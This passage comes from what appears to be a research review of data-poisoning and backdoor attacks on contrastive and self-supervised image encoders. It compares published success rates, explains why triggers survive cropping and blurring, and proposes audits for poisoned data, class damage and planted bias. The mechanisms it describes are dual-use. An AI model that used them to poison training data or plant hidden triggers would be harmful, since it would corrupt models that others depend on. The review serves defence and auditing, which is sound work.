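In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), the earliest of these attacks, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues put a small patch on pictures of the target class. The resulting classifiers recognised test images correctly without the patch, but assigned some patched images to the target class. This showed that a backdoor was possible, but not that it was reliable. Saha and colleagues reported the number of false positives, or patched images wrongly assigned to the target class. Zhang and colleagues point out that success is usually measured as a rate, and that these counts convert to a rate below 10 percent. For example, 250 false positives among 5,000 test images is a success rate of 5 percent.

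Li and colleagues investigated why the patch had so little effect. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 33 to 53 percent of the time when the patch was placed at random positions, but only about 11 percent of the time, close to chance, when it was always in the same corner. They attribute the drop to cropping.

PoisonedEncoder, by Liu and colleagues, is a targeted attack that exploits cropping. The attacker plants composite images that combine the chosen photograph with reference pictures of the target class. In the main experiment, 500 composites made up 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, and the classifier built on the encoder sorted images from STL10, which also has ten classes. The average similarity between the chosen photograph and the reference pictures rose from 0.183 with a clean encoder to 0.689 with the poisoned one. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials, while the classifier's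 accuracy fell only from 0.718 to 0.715.

With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 94 percent. A comparison with two older attacks, which Liu and colleagues adapted from other kinds of training, gives better evidence for the mechanism. One raised the similarity to 0.257 and succeeded in one of ten trials, and the other raised it to 0.463 and succeeded in five. Success increased with similarity, as we would expect if the moved embedding causes the error.

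Moving an embedding did not always make the attack succeed, however. In a separate test with nine trials per target class, the attack succeeded every time for most classes but only once for "dog". The classifier recognised 49.5 percent of ordinary dogs, so an embedding close to the reference dogs could still fall outside the region it labelled "dog". A low success rate can therefore come from a poor classifier rather than an unaffected encoder. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* notes that most studies of this kind measure only the performance of such downstream models.

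CTRL made the poison much harder to see. A picture can be described as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness or colour to fine texture. CTRL strengthens a few of these waves in pictures of the target class, which adds a faint, regular texture across each picture. In Li and colleagues' main results, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate ranges from 62 to 85 percent, depending on the training method.

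The rise and fall in entanglement mentioned earlier was measured by finding each triggered test image's 100 nearest neighbours among altered views of clean images and counting how many belonged to the target class. This share peaked at 100 percent and then fell to zero. The attack's success rate followed the same curve with a delay. In a supervised network, the success rate rose and stayed high. The comparison suggests that CTRL depends on where the encoder places triggered images.

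The effect can carry over to a classifier that does not have the target class. Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it. The classifier was 55.7 percent accurate on clean images and 20.5 percent accurate on triggered ones. When the target was "truck" and the new classifier had no such class, it tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as "bus" and "pickup truck".

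CorruptEncoder returned to composites and treated the chance of a useful split as something to maximise. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here $p_1(s)$ is the probability that a crop of size $s$ lies inside an object from the target class and misses the trigger, $p_2(s)$ is the probability that a crop of that size contains the entire trigger and misses the object, and $S$ is the largest crop size. The crop must contain the entire trigger because the encoder may not recognise part of one, whereas part of a dog still looks like a dog. When Zhang and colleagues varied the composition of the poisoned images, the success rate was highest where the calculated probability was highest. The 96.2 percent success rate reported earlier, at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, is an average over three runs. The attack needed only three reference pictures of the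 target class, so an attacker would have little trouble collecting material.

BLTO, by Sun and colleagues, optimises a trigger against a simulated training run. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack succeeded 96 to 99.8 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The simulation used SimSiam, but the trigger also worked against SimCLR and BYOL, so an attacker may not need to know which contrastive method the trainer uses.

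Noisy Alignment, by Chen, Gui and colleagues, places the trigger on unrelated pictures, which trains the encoder to ignore the rest of a triggered image, for the geometric reasons given earlier. The attack reached 65 to 97 percent on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. In the same tests, BadEncoder, whose attacker modifies the encoder directly, reached 94 to 98 percent, so poisoning the data came close to that level in the best case. The CIFAR-10 results, 73 to 86 percent, are harder to interpret because the paper gives the rate as 0.5 percent but the number of poisoned images as about 2,500, which is 5 percent of CIFAR-10.

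### How much depends on cropping

Three teams trained encoders on their own composites with and without random cropping. Success and accuracy are in percent.

| Attack | Success with cropping | Success without | Accuracy with cropping | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | 80 | 10 | 71.5 | 39.1 |
| CorruptEncoder | 89.9 | 2.0 | 61.2 | 31.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | 82.3 | 0.9 | 66.1 | 36.1 |

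The attacks nearly always fail, but the encoder also loses much of its usefulness, so the table alone cannot prove that cropping creates the association. A bad encoder might simply fail to learn the association.

Two further runs help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues kept random cropping and removed every other alteration. Accuracy fell to 44.7 percent, but CorruptEncoder still succeeded 69.3 percent of the time. Chen, Gui and colleagues kept the other alterations but required each crop to cover at least 80 percent of the picture, so that two crops could no longer show separate contents. Accuracy fell to 42.9 percent, and the success rate of Noisy Alignment dropped to 0.5 percent. The attacks and datasets differ, but the results fit the probability argument well. Zhang and colleagues also stopped their attack with a smaller loss of accuracy by taking both crops from nearby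 regions.

CTRL does not need the crops to show different things, but it is vulnerable to blurring, which removes fine texture. When Sun and colleagues added blurring to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6 to 1.0 percent, while BLTO's stayed at 99 percent. When Chen, Gui and colleagues removed blurring on CIFAR-10, CTRL's rate rose from 11–22 percent to 40–81 percent.

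### Why the success rates disagree

Most of the comparisons come from teams introducing a new attack, and the new attack nearly always won. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check because it doesn't promote a new attack. It tests six existing attacks in one set-up to find out whether a dataset's owner could use poisoning as a hidden mark to prove that someone had trained on the data.

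The table gives success rates on ImageNet-100 in percent, where chance is about 1 percent. The ranges cover different training methods, and the teams did not all use the same 100 classes.

| Attack | CTRL team | CorruptEncoder team | BLTO team | Noisy Alignment team | 2026 re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class images | 6–10 | 5.5 | 6–14 | 34–70 | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | 1.0–1.4 | 76.7 | – | – | – |
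| CTRL | 20–39 | 28.8 | 36–47 | 0.1–5 | near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | – | 96.2 | – | 20–55 | – |
| BLTO | – | – | 96–99.8 | 32–78 | about 80 |
| Noisy Alignment | – | – | – | 65–97 | about 85 to nearly 100 |

The gap between PoisonedEncoder's reported success rates, about 1 and 76.7 percent, comes mostly from a difference in the attack's goal. Li and colleagues ran it in its original form, which ties one photograph to the target class. The training data contained no trigger, so adding one at test time did nothing. Zhang and colleagues put a patch into the composites, which turned the attack into a backdoor. The tests also differed in their classes, poisoning rates and image size (Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels), but none of these differences could make a backdoor test succeed without a planted trigger. Even as a backdoor, the attack succeeded inconsistently, with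 rates from 7 to 61 percent across four target classes in another ImageNet subset.

The CTRL paper reports a success rate of at least 99 percent on CIFAR-10 in its abstract but 62 to 85 percent in its main table, because the trigger's strength at test time differs. An attacker has to keep the trigger faint in the training data but can use a stronger version on the trained model. With SimCLR, raising only the test-time strength increased the success rate from 36 to 99 percent, and the main table uses a strength in between. An auditor who tests a suspected trigger only at the strength found in the training data could therefore underestimate the backdoor.

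Blurring explains much of the variation in CTRL's results between papers. Li and colleagues trained without it, as Sun and colleagues did by default, whereas Chen, Gui and colleagues included it. Zhang and colleagues also included it but used a stronger trigger, which may be why they still measured 28.8 percent.

Blurring may also explain why CTRL succeeded only at chance level with MoCo v2 in the re-evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, Dai and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 97.9 percent of the time with SimCLR, 93.2 percent with SimSiam and about 66 percent with BYOL. They suspect that MoCo's slowly changing second encoder accounts for the difference. But the standard MoCo v2 recipe includes blurring, so a fair test would use the same alterations for all four methods. Neither explanation covers the gap between their 97.9 percent and the 32 percent that Sun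 and colleagues measured for the same attack, dataset and training method. The training recipes clearly differed, since clean accuracy was about 80 percent in one case and 90 percent in the other.

The size of the patch relative to the picture partly explains why the patch attack's success rate varies. Dai and colleagues kept the patch the same size in pixels, so it covered far less of a large ImageNet picture than of a tiny CIFAR-10 one. Their attack succeeded 13 to 39 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never on ImageNet-100. Chen, Gui and colleagues resized the patch for each dataset and got 34 to 70 percent on ImageNet-100. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues measured only 5.5 percent with a patch that was not much smaller. When Chen, Gui and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network on the same poisoned ImageNet-100 data, the attack succeeded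 24.8 percent of the time, so training without labels made the backdoor more effective in that test.

Chen, Gui and colleagues tested BLTO's triggered CIFAR-10 images on clean encoders and found that 80 to 90 percent were already classified as the target class. The trigger had become so similar to the target class that it worked without any poisoned training data. By their figures, poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, clean encoders accounted for 9 to 31 points of BLTO's success, so poisoning contributed more there.

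Sun and colleagues report a row without a backdoor, which shows about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on ImageNet-100. The two papers contradict each other only if those images carried the trigger. Clean images would be expected to give these rates, because a good classifier assigns about one tenth of a balanced ten-class test set to any one class. Dai and colleagues found that BLTO succeeded 91 to 93 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, but that result does not show how much of the effect comes from poisoning. Poisoning's contribution can be measured by showing the same triggered images to an encoder trained on clean data and subtracting its rate.

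The largest unresolved conflict is over composite images. In the re-evaluation, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder both had success rates of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, which is chance. Dai and colleagues argue that these attacks work only if the target class is absent from the pre-training data, because thousands of clean images of that class, such as trucks, would otherwise interfere with the planted link between the trigger and the class.

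The original experiments do not fit that explanation. CorruptEncoder reached 96.2 percent in a test that used the same 100 classes for pre-training and classification, so the pre-training data included the target class. Liu and colleagues also tested a backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder with "airplane" as the target, and it succeeded 96.5 percent of the time over ten trials, although CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 aeroplanes. The re-evaluation describes the original PoisonedEncoder, which has no trigger. If the team ran that version, a success rate at chance level is expected. CorruptEncoder does have a trigger, so its failure needs another explanation, which could be the small images, the choice of target class or a difference in the implementation.

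Noisy Alignment did well in both sets of tests. Dai and colleagues measured more than 88 percent for it with all four training methods on CIFAR-10, and it also did best on ImageNet-100. It relies on composite images too, so the failure of the other two doesn't justify ignoring composites when inspecting data.

### What a reviewer can look for

At the poisoning rates in these experiments, browsing a random sample is worthwhile. If 0.5 percent of a dataset is poisoned, a sample of 1,000 pictures contains five poisoned ones on average, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 percent. A reviewer should set aside pictures that combine unrelated contents, especially those with a sharp internal border or an object that seems pasted onto its background. This will also select collages, screenshots and product comparisons.

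Repetition distinguishes suspicious composite images from harmless ones. Targeted poisoning requires the same photograph to appear repeatedly beside pictures of one class. CorruptEncoder's 650 poisoned images used three reference objects, so each appeared about 217 times on average, against changing backgrounds. Noisy Alignment used many different reference pictures in its main tests, which weakens this clue, but its trigger still recurs.

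Liu and colleagues tried to automate the search by removing duplicates, sorting the remaining pictures into 100 groups by their pixel values and flagging the four tightest groups. This caught simple composites, but it missed nearly all composites when the attacker cropped the contents differently each time before combining them. The varied cropping also made the attack less successful, though it still often worked after the filtering. Comparing parts of pictures should be harder to evade than comparing whole pictures. A reviewer could use a trusted encoder to embed several regions of each picture, then look for a region that recurs next to unrelated content. None of these teams tested that approach, and logos and stock photographs would cause false alarms.

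Finding a small patch requires a search over positions if its location varies between images, because averaging the images pixel by pixel makes it disappear. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) automate the search by training a model on the suspect data and using it to find poisoned examples. Triggers like those of CTRL and BLTO have no compact patch to find.

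Dai and colleagues compared poisoned images with their originals using a structural similarity score, where 1 means that two images are identical:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class images | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| CTRL | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BLTO | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The strongest attack in these tests is also the easiest to see, but the similarity scores only partly predict what a person would notice. A patch can score 0.99 because it changes only a small part of a large image, yet someone who looks at that part will see it. Computing the score also requires the original image, which a reviewer of scraped data does not have.

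CTRL's texture is nearly invisible in a single picture, but it might show up in the average frequency spectrum of many pictures. A frequency spectrum measures how strong each wave is in an image. Suppose the strength of one wave varies between clean images with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a trigger raises it by $2\sigma$ in 500 of 50,000 images. The average over the dataset rises by $0.02\sigma$, about 4.5 times the sampling error of $0.0045\sigma$. If a reviewer first groups similar pictures and all 500 fall into a group of 5,000, the group's average rises by $0.2\sigma$, or 14 times its sampling error. Checking colour separately from brightness makes sense because CTRL alters colour, where people are less likely to notice a change.

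This calculation requires the reviewer to know what the clean average should be. Cameras, resizing and file compression all change the spectrum, so an unusual peak may only mean that many pictures came from the same website. Comparing groups of pictures from one source reduces that problem. The method is also poorly suited to detecting BLTO, whose trigger changes with the picture and may leave no consistent peak.

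Looking at embeddings instead of pixels does not reliably expose CTRL either. Li and colleagues tested SCAn, a detector that looks for unusual groups of embeddings within a class. In supervised networks, at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, it found 97 percent of images with a patch and 63 percent of those with CTRL's kind of trigger. In a SimCLR encoder poisoned by CTRL, it found 28 percent, because the triggered images had mixed with genuine ones. They also tested activation clustering, which looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples inside the target class. It failed to identify the target class even with the class labels, which a reviewer of unlabelled data would not have.

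## Checking for damage to whole classes and groups

The attacks described so far change how a model treats one photograph, one class or inputs with a trigger, and leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Indiscriminate poisoning can also be hard to notice, even though it makes the encoder worse at everything, because the training curves can look normal while it happens. Damage to a single class or group of people may not show up in an average.

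### How a shortcut replaces useful features

In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) were the first to attack contrastive training this way. By default they altered every training image, changing each colour value by at most 3 percent of its range, a change people are unlikely to notice. They then trained encoders on the altered images and fitted linear probes on clean, labelled ones. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the more damaging of their two kinds of poison.

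| Training data and method | Clean | Random noise of the same size | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 19.9 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 |

Random noise of the same size did little harm, so the damage comes from the pattern of the changes. The poison gives each image a cue that survives cropping and colour changes. An encoder can match views of an image by that cue alone and reach a low loss without learning much about what the image shows.

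He and colleagues tracked the alignment loss during a SimCLR run, on both the poisoned images and clean versions of them. It fell much lower on the poisoned images. At the end of the run, two views of a poisoned image nearly always had a cosine similarity close to 1, while two views of a clean image could have a similarity as low as 0, as if they came from unrelated pictures. Someone who monitors only the training loss sees only the poisoned curve, so training appears to have succeeded.

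The damage carried over to other tasks. When the encoder was trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, a probe fitted on clean CIFAR-100 images reached 16.7 percent accuracy instead of 47.2, and one fitted on clean STL-10 images reached 43.1 percent instead of 78.2.

### Transfer between training methods

An attacker may not know which method the trainer will use. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent when the attacker creates the poison with one method and the trainer uses another.

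| Poison | Trained with SimCLR | Trained with MoCo | Trained with BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pattern per image, made with SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Separate pattern per image, made with BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| One pattern per class, made with SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| One pattern per class, made with BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Adding a different poison pattern to each image does the most damage to SimCLR, but these patterns transfer poorly to other contrastive learning methods. Using one pattern per class transfers well but requires class labels. He et al. believe that MoCo and BYOL are less affected because they compare the outputs of two different encoders, so the poison has to make an image's views match even when they pass through different encoders.

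SimCLR's negatives may explain why a shared pattern hurts it less than separate patterns do. In a batch of 512 images from ten balanced classes, each view has about 100 negatives from its own class. If the encoder used only the class's pattern, it could not tell the other view of the same image from those negatives, so the loss could not drop below $\log 101\approx 4.6$. To lower the loss further, the encoder would have to learn something about the individual image. BYOL has no explicit negatives, and it is the only method for which a shared pattern did slightly more damage than separate ones.

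### Poisoning only part of the data

When an attacker controls only part of the data, the right comparison is with an encoder trained on the clean part alone. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, with a separate pattern per image, the accuracies in percent were:

| Share poisoned | Trained on everything | Trained on the clean part only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1 | 70.6 |
| 80% | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| 50% | 83.7 | 85.2 |
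| 20% | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| 5% | 89.6 | 89.5 |

When 90 percent of the images are poisoned, they lower accuracy by 11.5 points more than leaving them out would. The extra loss is 1.5 points at 50 percent, and there is no extra loss at 20 percent. An outsider who plants a few web pages therefore can't ruin an encoder this way. The attack is more realistic when a dataset comes from one or a few suppliers, and He et al. give the examples of a hospital that shares X-rays and a weather service that shares satellite images.

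### Why poison made for supervised training often fails

Poison for supervised training also creates a shortcut, but it links a pattern to a label, and contrastive training doesn't use labels. In tests by He and colleagues, a well-known supervised poison cut a supervised network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9 percent but left SimCLR at 91.3 percent. Contrastive training also alters the images, often by turning them grey, which weakens patterns that depend on colour.

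In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested SimCLR against 13 attacks designed for supervised training. Ten left accuracy between 86.1 and 90.6 percent, compared with 91.3 percent on clean data. The other three lowered it to between 37.3 and 48.4 percent.

Those three belong to a family called adversarial poisoning, for which He and colleagues had measured a much milder 81.5 percent. The results probably differ because He and colleagues fitted their probe on clean images, while Wang and colleagues normally fitted theirs on the poisoned ones, assuming that a data thief has nothing else. When Wang and colleagues switched to clean images, much of the accuracy came back for these three attacks, but not for the poison that He and colleagues had designed. So an encoder can compute useful features and still do badly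 in a test, because the probe learned a boundary from poisoned images that doesn't suit clean ones. Refitting the probe on trusted images, as described earlier, distinguishes this case from one where the encoder's features are damaged.

A more direct check compares the encoder's behaviour on clean and poisoned versions of the same images:

$$\mathcal{AG}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\text{clean})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\text{poisoned})\qquad \mathcal{UG}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(\text{clean})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(\text{poisoned})$$

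Across 16 attacks, SimCLR's accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap $\mathcal{AG}$ and −0.88 with the uniformity gap $\mathcal{UG}$. The alignment gap was at most 0.12 for the ten weak attacks and at least 0.17 for the six strong ones. However, the gaps rank the strong attacks poorly. The attack that reduced accuracy to 37.3 percent had smaller gaps than one that reduced it to 48.1 percent.

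An auditor rarely has clean originals of suspect images, but can use new photographs of the same kind from a trusted source instead. Even without poisoning, an encoder matches views of its training images better than views of new images, because it memorises them. The auditor therefore needs a baseline for this gap from an encoder trained on data known to be clean.

### Poison that works against both, and its use as protection

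Much of this research is meant to help people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company that scrapes the photographs can't train a useful model on them. The altered images are known as unlearnable examples. If an auditor finds them in a dataset, their owner may have altered them to object to scraping rather than to attack the model.

A scraper can try both supervised and contrastive training, so protection has to work against both. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) was an early attempt to extend supervised poison to training without labels. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a version made with SimCLR cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.6 percent for supervised training and 48.1 percent for SimCLR, but BYOL still reached 79.5 percent. Their own method designs the poison for a supervised network trained with the stronger image alterations used in contrastive training.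 On ImageNet-100, it reduced supervised accuracy from 77.8 to 5.1 percent. The accuracy of four contrastive methods fell from 61.8–65.8 percent to 4.7–7.5 percent.

This protection is fragile if the aim is to make the whole model useless. On CIFAR-10, leaving 5 percent of the images unaltered raised supervised accuracy from 18.9 to 75.6 percent and SimCLR's from 52.4 to 69.7 percent. An owner may only want the model to gain nothing from the protected images. In He and colleagues' partial-poisoning experiments, whether the protection achieved this depended on the kind of poison. With a separate pattern per image, adding the poisoned images never raised the encoder's accuracy by more than a few tenths of a point. With one pattern per class, the encoder still learned from them. When 90 percent of the data was poisoned, accuracy was 76.5 percent with the poisoned images and 70.6 percent without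 them.

Captioned images are harder to protect. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that altering only the images gave weak protection against CLIP-style training. A supervised dataset has few enough labels to pair each with one pattern, but captions are nearly all different, so a network has trouble learning any simple link between patterns and captions. Altering the captions as well gave the network a consistent link to learn and protected the data better.

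Starting from a pre-trained network also weakens the protection. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of unlearnable example on supervised networks. Networks trained from scratch reached between 11.8 and 18.5 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With pre-trained weights and the first two of four blocks frozen, accuracy rose to between 43.2 and 79.3 percent. They attribute this to early layers trained on natural images, which filter out patterns unlike natural image content. The result fits the small losses that Lu and colleagues measured with frozen contrastive encoders, and it suggests that someone who adapts a trusted encoder is less vulnerable to this kind of poison than someone who trains from scratch.

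### Attacks on cluster assignments

Deep contrastive clustering has no separate classifier. The model sorts images into a chosen number of clusters, $K$, while it learns the embeddings, so poison can affect both the embeddings and the clusters in one training run.

For each image, the model outputs a probability for every cluster. Take a batch of images and write $y_k^a$ for the list of their probabilities for cluster $k$ under one set of views, and $y_k^b$ for the list under the other set. Training treats the two lists as a positive pair and the lists for other clusters as negatives:

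$$\hat\ell_k=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(y_k^a,y_k^b)/\tau_C)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(y_k^a,y_j^b)/\tau_C)+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(y_k^a,y_j^a)/\tau_C)}$$

Here $\tau_C$ is the temperature for clusters. The model also trains with an ordinary contrastive loss on single images, and an extra term stops it from putting everything in one cluster. If a trigger survives cropping and colour changes, the image loss makes triggered images more alike, and the cluster loss then rewards the model for assigning them to clusters consistently. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes this as a double reinforcement, but its experiments do not separate the two effects.

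In the main experiments of that October 2026 study, the researchers gave each class its own trigger in the training data, then tested the model on images carrying another class's trigger. The table shows clustering accuracy in percent, with 10 percent of the training images poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean model, clean images | Poisoned model, clean images | Poisoned model, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
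| ImageNet-10 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | 36.6 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| STL-10 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 10.4 |

The triggers alone lowered the clean model's accuracy by at most half a point, so the effect came from the poisoning. The drop in accuracy on clean dog images is probably not reliable. At poisoning rates of 5 and 15 percent, accuracy on the same images was 40.5 and 37.2 percent, both higher than the clean model's, which suggests that results on this dataset vary a good deal between runs.

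At the other poisoning rates, accuracy on triggered STL-10 images was between 8.4 and 9.6 percent. Clustering accuracy is usually calculated with whichever matching of clusters to classes gives the highest score, and with ten clusters and ten classes that score can't be below 10 percent. This is because there are ten matchings that each pair every cluster with a different class, chosen so that each image is correct in exactly one of them. Their accuracies add up to 100 percent, so the best must be at least 10 percent. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. They may have kept the matching from the clean images, in which case a whole class could move together to another cluster and every image in it would count as wrong.

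Normalised mutual information helps here because it ignores cluster names. It measures how much information an image's cluster provides about its class, on a scale of 0 to 100. For the poisoned STL-10 model in the table, it fell from 68.5 on clean images to 43.6 on triggered ones. The groups were seriously damaged but had not dissolved, although an accuracy of 10.4 percent would suggest they had.

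Poisoning a single ImageNet-10 class also affected the others. Accuracy fell from 89.3 to 80.5 percent when the trigger appeared on images from classes that contained no poison during training. The attack also worked on three other clustering models, whose accuracy on ImageNet-10 was between 28.8 and 70.9 percent, compared with about 90 percent for clean models. Four other kinds of trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.7 to 5.5 points, so much of the effect comes from the default trigger. All of these tests poisoned at least 5 percent of a small dataset, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a collection of millions of images.

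### Why some classes are harder to attack

Average attack success rates can hide large differences between classes. In the PoisonedEncoder test mentioned earlier, the attack succeeded every time for most target classes, but in only one of nine trials for "dog" and five for "monkey". Liu and colleagues attribute these low rates to the classifier, which recognised only about half of ordinary dogs and monkeys, compared with an average of 71.5 percent for the other classes.

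Nine trials are enough to support only part of that pattern. Nine successes out of nine are consistent with a true rate above about 70 percent, five with a rate of 27 to 81 percent, and one with a rate of 2 to 44 percent. "Dog" therefore clearly differs from the classes at 100 percent, but "monkey" may not. Two weak classes are also too few to establish that low accuracy is the cause.

Results for the chosen photograph's true class support the same interpretation. Photographs of dogs, deer and birds were among the easiest to push into another class, and ships and aeroplanes were among the hardest. "Dog" was therefore a hard class to push photographs into and an easy one to push them out of. A classifier that recognises dogs poorly would produce both results, even if the poison moved the embeddings equally far for every class. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the encoder represents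 some classes more robustly. Comparing how similar the chosen photograph is to the reference pictures for each target class would help decide between these explanations.

A low attack success rate against "dog" in an audit does not mean the class is safe, because the encoder may already place the poisoned photograph among the reference dogs. If it does, the attack could succeed when someone later trains a better dog classifier on the same encoder.

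Per-class accuracy can expose broad damage, but it won't reveal an attack that moves a single photograph into another class. With CIFAR-10 for pre-training and STL-10 for classification, accuracy on the target class fell from 70.2 to 69.8 percent under the attack, and accuracy on the photograph's true class rose from 74.2 to 74.5 percent.

### Planted bias and ordinary bias

Poisoning could in principle change how a model represents a group of people. Yang and colleagues redirected searches for sheep towards aeroplanes with a small number of false pairs, and the same mechanism could link a group to crime or a politician to a scandal. There is little direct evidence for this. Their experiments used everyday object classes, and "person" was one of the harder classes to redirect searches to.

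The evidence on bias in CLIP mostly concerns ordinary web data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in more than 276 million bounding boxes by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. They found that the dataset disproportionately linked men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related and negative content. How often gender and other content appeared together in the data predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also suggests that uneven representation of demographic groups in CLIP's training data may be a root cause of its bias.

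These findings suggest that a model's associations follow those in its data, which makes planted bias plausible. They do not show how many planted pairs would shift an association that millions of ordinary pairs already support. A biased model also does not prove that anyone has tampered with its data.

Fair representation learning, a neighbouring field, trains embeddings to contain as little information as possible about a sensitive attribute, such as sex. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) describes a data poisoning attack that tries to make the embeddings reveal as much as possible about that attribute. The attack shows that planted data can target fairness, but fair representation learning uses a different training method from CLIP's.

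In the closest test on faces, Chen, Yin and colleagues (*FIDA*, August 2026) put a backdoor into a face encoder trained with SimCLR and measured the effects separately for each race label in UTKFace, a set of labelled face photographs. They did this by fine-tuning the trained encoder with a malicious loss, not by poisoning its training data. The attack's target was "White", and its success rate for each of the other four groups was between 99.1 and 99.7 percent. Rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for differences between groups. A weaker attack, such as one that relies on poisoned data, might affect groups less evenly.

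The same test shows that overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. The classifier labelled 76.3 percent of all faces correctly with the clean encoder and 76.9 percent with the backdoored one. For the 351 faces labelled "Others", the figures were 27.9 and 27.1 percent. They differ by only three photographs, so the attack did not cause the low accuracy for this group. But the group makes up only 7 percent of the test set, so even if the classifier had got every one of these faces wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by just two points.

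The triggers were changes to facial appearance, such as thicker eyebrows or glasses. Some people have these features naturally and could set off the backdoor by accident, perhaps more often in some groups than in others. Chen and colleagues raise this concern but do not measure how often this would happen.

### Checks by class and by group

The basic check is a table of true classes against predicted classes, made for the suspect encoder and for a clean encoder trained in the same way. Suppose a test set has 100 equally common classes and accuracy on one of them falls from 80 to 30 percent. Average accuracy drops by only half a point, which is easy to dismiss, but the table shows both the loss and the classes that received the misclassified images. How often the model predicts each class is also worth checking, because a class that wrongly receives images from many others may still have high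 accuracy.

Accuracy estimates are noisy for classes with few test images. With 50 test images and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is almost six percentage points, so among 100 such classes several will be off by more than ten points by chance. Flagged classes therefore need a second test on new images. Training the clean encoder more than once shows how much each class's accuracy varies without poison.

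For groups of people, the auditor should make the same table for each group and report the number of images beside each accuracy figure. Combinations such as older women with dark skin need their own rows if there are enough images. A catch-all label like "Others" can mix groups with very different results. For a clustering model, the auditor can instead make a table of classes against clusters, which shows whether a class has split, merged with another or simply moved to a different cluster.

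Accuracy does not cover associations, which matter most in image search. For two groups of images $g$ and $h$ and the embedding $w$ of a text such as "a criminal", an auditor can compute

$$b=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x\in g}f(x)^\top w-\frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{x\in h}f(x)^\top w$$

where $|g|$ and $|h|$ are the numbers of images. A positive $b$ means that the encoder places the text closer to group $g$. The two sets should match in pose, clothing and background, or the score will pick up those differences as well.

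To tell planted bias from ordinary bias, an auditor can retrain the encoder without the suspect source and check whether $b$ changes by more than it does when the same number of random pairs is removed. This is more reliable than looking only at the size of $b$, which can be large with either kind of bias, or comparing the encoder with a public CLIP model, which has also learned bias from web data. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. A smaller model trained on a sample of the data takes less, but its associations may not match those of the full encoder.

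## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

Published attacks on contrastive encoders have used from three poisoned examples to an entire training set. The amount depends mainly on the attacker's goal and whether the training data have captions. In the table below, the image–text figures come from Carlini and Terzis, and the image-only figures for one chosen image come from Liu and colleagues. The image-only backdoor figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for the indiscriminate case come from He and colleagues. Ranges in the table cover different downstream classifiers.

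| Kind of attack | Training data | Number poisoned | Rate | Success | Trained models per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image, image–text | 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | 32 |
| One chosen image, image–text | 15 million pairs | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% | 32 |
| Backdoor, image–text | 3 million pairs | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% | 32 |
| One chosen image, image-only | 50,000 images | 500 | 1% | 50–90% | 10 |
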